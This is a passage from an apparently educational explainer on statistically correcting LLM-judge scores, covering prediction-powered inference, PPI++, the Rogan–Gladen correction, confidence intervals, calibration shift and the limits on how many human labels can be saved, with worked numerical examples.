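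### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, uses the same idea. It takes the judge's average over many unrated summaries and corrects it by the average gap between people and the judge on the rated ones. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to the evaluation of AI models. The estimate is

λ × (judge's mean on unrated summaries) + mean on rated summaries of (human rating − λ × judge's score)

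The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores count. With λ = 1, the formula adds the full average gap to the judge's mean, and with λ = 0, it doesn't use the judge's scores.

Suppose people and an LLM judge have both rated five summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge's mean score is 4.0 on thousands of other summaries that people have not rated.

| Summary | Human rating | Judge's score | Human minus judge |
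|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 4.2 | −0.6 |

With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4. This is lower than the human average of 3.6 because the judge scored the five sampled summaries 0.2 points higher than the rest, which suggests that they were slightly better.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. When the unrated summaries far outnumber the rated ones, this λ is the covariance between the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. In the example, λ is 0.86 and the estimate is 3.6 + 0.86 × (4.0 − 4.2) = 3.43. In this form, PPI++ is the control-variates estimator with an LLM judge as the metric.

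Five ratings are far too few in practice. Suppose physicians rate 200 summaries, with a standard deviation of 1, and single ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the judge's scores. The share of ratings no longer needed is the square of this correlation, 0.36, which already accounts for annotator noise. The 95% interval shrinks from about ±0.14 to ±0.11 points, as if physicians had rated 313 summaries.

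Boyeau and colleagues measured gains of similar size, though not on summaries. They used GPT-4o mini to judge about 16,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Adding the judge's ratings increased the effective sample size by 20 to 25%, so 100 human votes gave estimates as precise as 120 to 125 votes would have given alone. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20 to 35%, which means 17 to 26% fewer votes were needed for the same precision. For image classifiers and models that predict the effects of protein mutations, the gain was about 50%. In the protein test, however, fixing λ at 1 gave worse results than using the laboratory measurements alone.

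PPI corrects a judge's average score without needing to know why the judge is biased. Correcting for a suspected cause of bias can backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried correcting a judge for summary length on SummEval, where longer summaries tended to have higher human scores, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

### When only a few people have rated summaries

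With few ratings, the estimate of λ can be badly wrong. If the person in the example had given summary 5 a 5 instead of a 3, λ would have fallen from 0.86 to 0. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) examined this problem by estimating how often language models refuse requests. It compared estimates from small human-labelled samples with the known rate in a dataset of more than 50,000 answers. PPI++ usually helped, but for some models its average error was up to 20% larger than the error from using the human labels alone.

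The failures seem to occur mainly when the automated labels vary little. The formula for λ divides by the variance of these labels, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. A judge that gives nearly every summary a 5 for factual consistency could cause the same problem.

Eyre and Madras propose adding a positive constant to the variance before dividing, as in ridge regression, which makes λ smaller and more stable. In the example, a constant of 0.2 lowers λ from 0.86 to 0.63. On data where PPI++ did worse than human labels alone, their version had about 10% less error than using only the human labels. The benefit was greatest with around 20 labels and mostly disappeared with larger samples.

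Sometimes a team only needs to know whether a system meets a standard, such as no more than 10% bad summaries. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a method for this decision. It goes through the human labels one at a time and adjusts the judge's weight based on how accurate the judge has been so far. In a simulation, the weight settled near 0.9 for a judge that was 99% accurate, 0.5 for one that was 90% accurate, and 0 for one that was 70% accurate. The method keeps the risk of approving a substandard system below a chosen limit, even with small samples.

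### Correcting pass rates

Many judges return a pass or a fail instead of a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends correcting their pass rates with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of good summaries that it passes) and specificity (the share of bad summaries that it fails). A team estimates both from a calibration set of summaries that both people and the judge have assessed.

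The judge passes some good summaries and some bad ones, so

Judged pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

True rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 60% of summaries, the true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50. In a set of 1,000 summaries, the judge would pass 450 of the 500 good ones and 150 of the 500 bad ones, which is 600 in all, or 60%.

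This judge's pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. The judge also makes systems look more alike. For example, two systems with true rates of 0.50 and 0.60 have judged rates of 0.60 and 0.66.

The same approach works for scores from 1 to 5, but the team then has to estimate how often the judge gives each score to summaries at each true level. This means estimating 25 probabilities instead of four, which requires enough human-rated examples at every level. If few summaries deserve a 1 or a 2, the team may have to merge those scores.

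### The confidence interval and the number of labels

The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge has seen a limited number of summaries and because its sensitivity and specificity are only estimates. Write p for the judged pass rate over n summaries, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. If the calibration set contains m₁ good and m₀ bad summaries, the variance of θ is approximately

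[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments that improve the interval for small samples. In their simulations, the interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whereas an interval that treated the judge's verdicts as correct almost never did.

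For the judge above, suppose n is 10,000 and the calibration set has 100 good and 100 bad summaries. The variance is (0.000024 + 0.000525 + 0.000225)/0.36 = 0.00215, so the interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.59. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so judging more summaries would hardly narrow the interval. An interval 0.1 wide would require at least 640 human labels.

Lee and colleagues give a much lower figure of about 200 labels, but for a judged pass rate of 0.30, which corresponds to a true pass rate of zero with this judge. The interval is unusually short in that case because it can't extend below zero. Even then, their formula needs nearly 200 labels of each kind, not 200 in total, to bring the interval's length below 0.1.

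Using 200 human labels without the judge would give a narrower interval, from 0.43 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even when the true rate is 0.5, the most favourable case. If both are 0.9, the corrected judge is more precise only for true rates between 0.17 and 0.83. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of answers, GPT-4.1 mini already met it.

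A better split between good and bad summaries can shorten the interval. The best ratio of bad to good is roughly (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)). For the judge above, this is 1.15, or about 107 bad and 93 good summaries out of 200. But nobody knows which summaries are bad before reading them. If 10% are bad, finding 100 bad ones means reading about 1,000. Reading only the summaries that the judge rejected would be faster, but that sample can't be used to estimate specificity.

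### When the calibration summaries differ from the new ones

A team may want to reuse last year's ratings after its summaries have improved. Suppose half the summaries in the old calibration set were good, 80% of the new ones are good, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.9 and 0.7. The judge then passes 78% of the new summaries.

| Method | Estimated pass rate (true rate 0.80) | What must stay the same |
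|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw pass rate | 0.78 | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out |
| Human pass rate in the old set | 0.50 | The share of good summaries |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 0.68 | The average gap between people and the judge |
| Share of passed and failed summaries that were good in the old set | 0.61 | How often a pass or a fail is right |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.80 | Sensitivity and specificity |

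Only the Rogan–Gladen correction finds the true rate by design. The raw pass rate comes close only because 80% happens to be near the point where this judge's errors cancel out. PPI subtracts ten points because the judge overestimated the pass rate by that much on the old set, but the judge slightly underestimates it on the new set.

Methods that are robust to such a shift give less precise estimates. The next table shows how many human labels each method needs, compared with using labels alone, when the calibration set is a random sample of the summaries being evaluated and the judge has assessed an unlimited number of them.

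| Sensitivity and specificity | True pass rate | PPI with the best λ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 50% | 38% fewer | 67% more |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 50% | 64% fewer | 44% fewer |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 90% | 39% fewer | 56% more |

PPI is therefore the better choice when a team can rate a fresh random sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise, so it is worth using mainly when the team has to reuse old ratings.

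A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also change. For example, a judge may miss more errors in long summaries, so its specificity would fall if a new system wrote longer ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long texts, then combining the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs. Both approaches need enough human labels in every group.

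### One calibration set for several systems

Reusing the same ratings for several systems avoids further human work but can bias the corrected scores, because a judge may find errors more easily in one system's summaries than in another's. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both an old system and a new one, but its specificity is 0.7 for the old system and only 0.5 for the new one, which makes subtler mistakes. If 80% of the new system's summaries are good, the judge passes 82% of all the summaries from that system. Correcting this figure with the old specificity gives (0.82 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.87, so the new system looks seven points better than it is.

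Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived a formula for this error. If A is the new system and B the system that supplied the ratings,

Bias = [θ_A × (q₁,A − q₁,B) − (1 − θ_A) × (q₀,A − q₀,B)] / J_B

J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. Dividing by J magnifies any difference between the systems, especially when the judge is weak.

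Fiedler tested the methods on answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed. The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
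| Raw judge verdicts | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.037 | −0.002 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.009 | +0.149 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared calibration labels put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to −0.19. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. The shared correction used Qwen's J for both models, so it made the judge's difference of −0.127, which already had the wrong sign, about 2.6 times as large. With separate labels for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval no longer ruled out a lead for Gemma, but it ran from −0.64 to +0.53, too wide to be useful.

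PPI++ with separate labels correctly favoured Gemma, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. It was still unreliable in biology, because its interval of 0.06 to 0.24 excluded the true difference. In maths, law and engineering, its intervals contained the true difference with both judges.

PPI++ loses its advantage over the Rogan–Gladen correction when systems share one set of human ratings. Fiedler showed that λ, the weight on the judge's scores, must then equal 1/J to keep the estimate unbiased, where J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. This makes PPI++ identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction. When each system has its own ratings, λ shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate relies more on the human ratings.

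Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. Estimating these requires some human labels for every system, so shared calibration reduces labelling by less than it otherwise would. A small difference does not prove that sharing is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were almost equally accurate. When two systems summarise the same documents, the confidence interval for their difference should also account for this pairing, for example by resampling whole documents.

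### A limit on the saving

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate pass rate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) showed that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of cases can still overestimate or underestimate the pass rate by ten points, depending on which mistakes it makes. If it overestimates one system's pass rate by ten points and underestimates another's by ten, it can rank them wrongly even when their true pass rates are almost 20 points apart.

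Human labels can remove this bias, but Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge assesses. The best method reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Halving the number requires r² = 0.5, which is the highest value such a judge can reach.

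The judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 saves fewer human labels when most of a system's summaries are good. Suppose 900 of 1,000 summaries are good. The judge correctly fails 90 of the 100 bad ones, but it also fails 90 good ones, so half of its failures are false alarms. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as the share of good summaries, and it saves only 39% of the labels. When only half the summaries are good, its accuracy is still 90%, well above the share of good summaries, and the saving rises to 64%.

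The proof assumes that people and the judge both give pass/fail ratings, that the labelled cases are a random sample, that the human labels are correct, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. A slightly weaker version of the limit applies when the judge gives a continuous score. In tests on MMLU questions and on chatbot answers from MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings in labels only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

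Finding errors in a summary may be easier than writing a summary without them, so a judge could be more accurate than the summariser even if the same model does both jobs. The limit would not apply then, but annotator noise would still restrict how many human ratings the judge could save. If the ratings are as noisy as the overall ratings that Chaganty and colleagues collected, even a perfect judge can't reduce the number needed by more than half.
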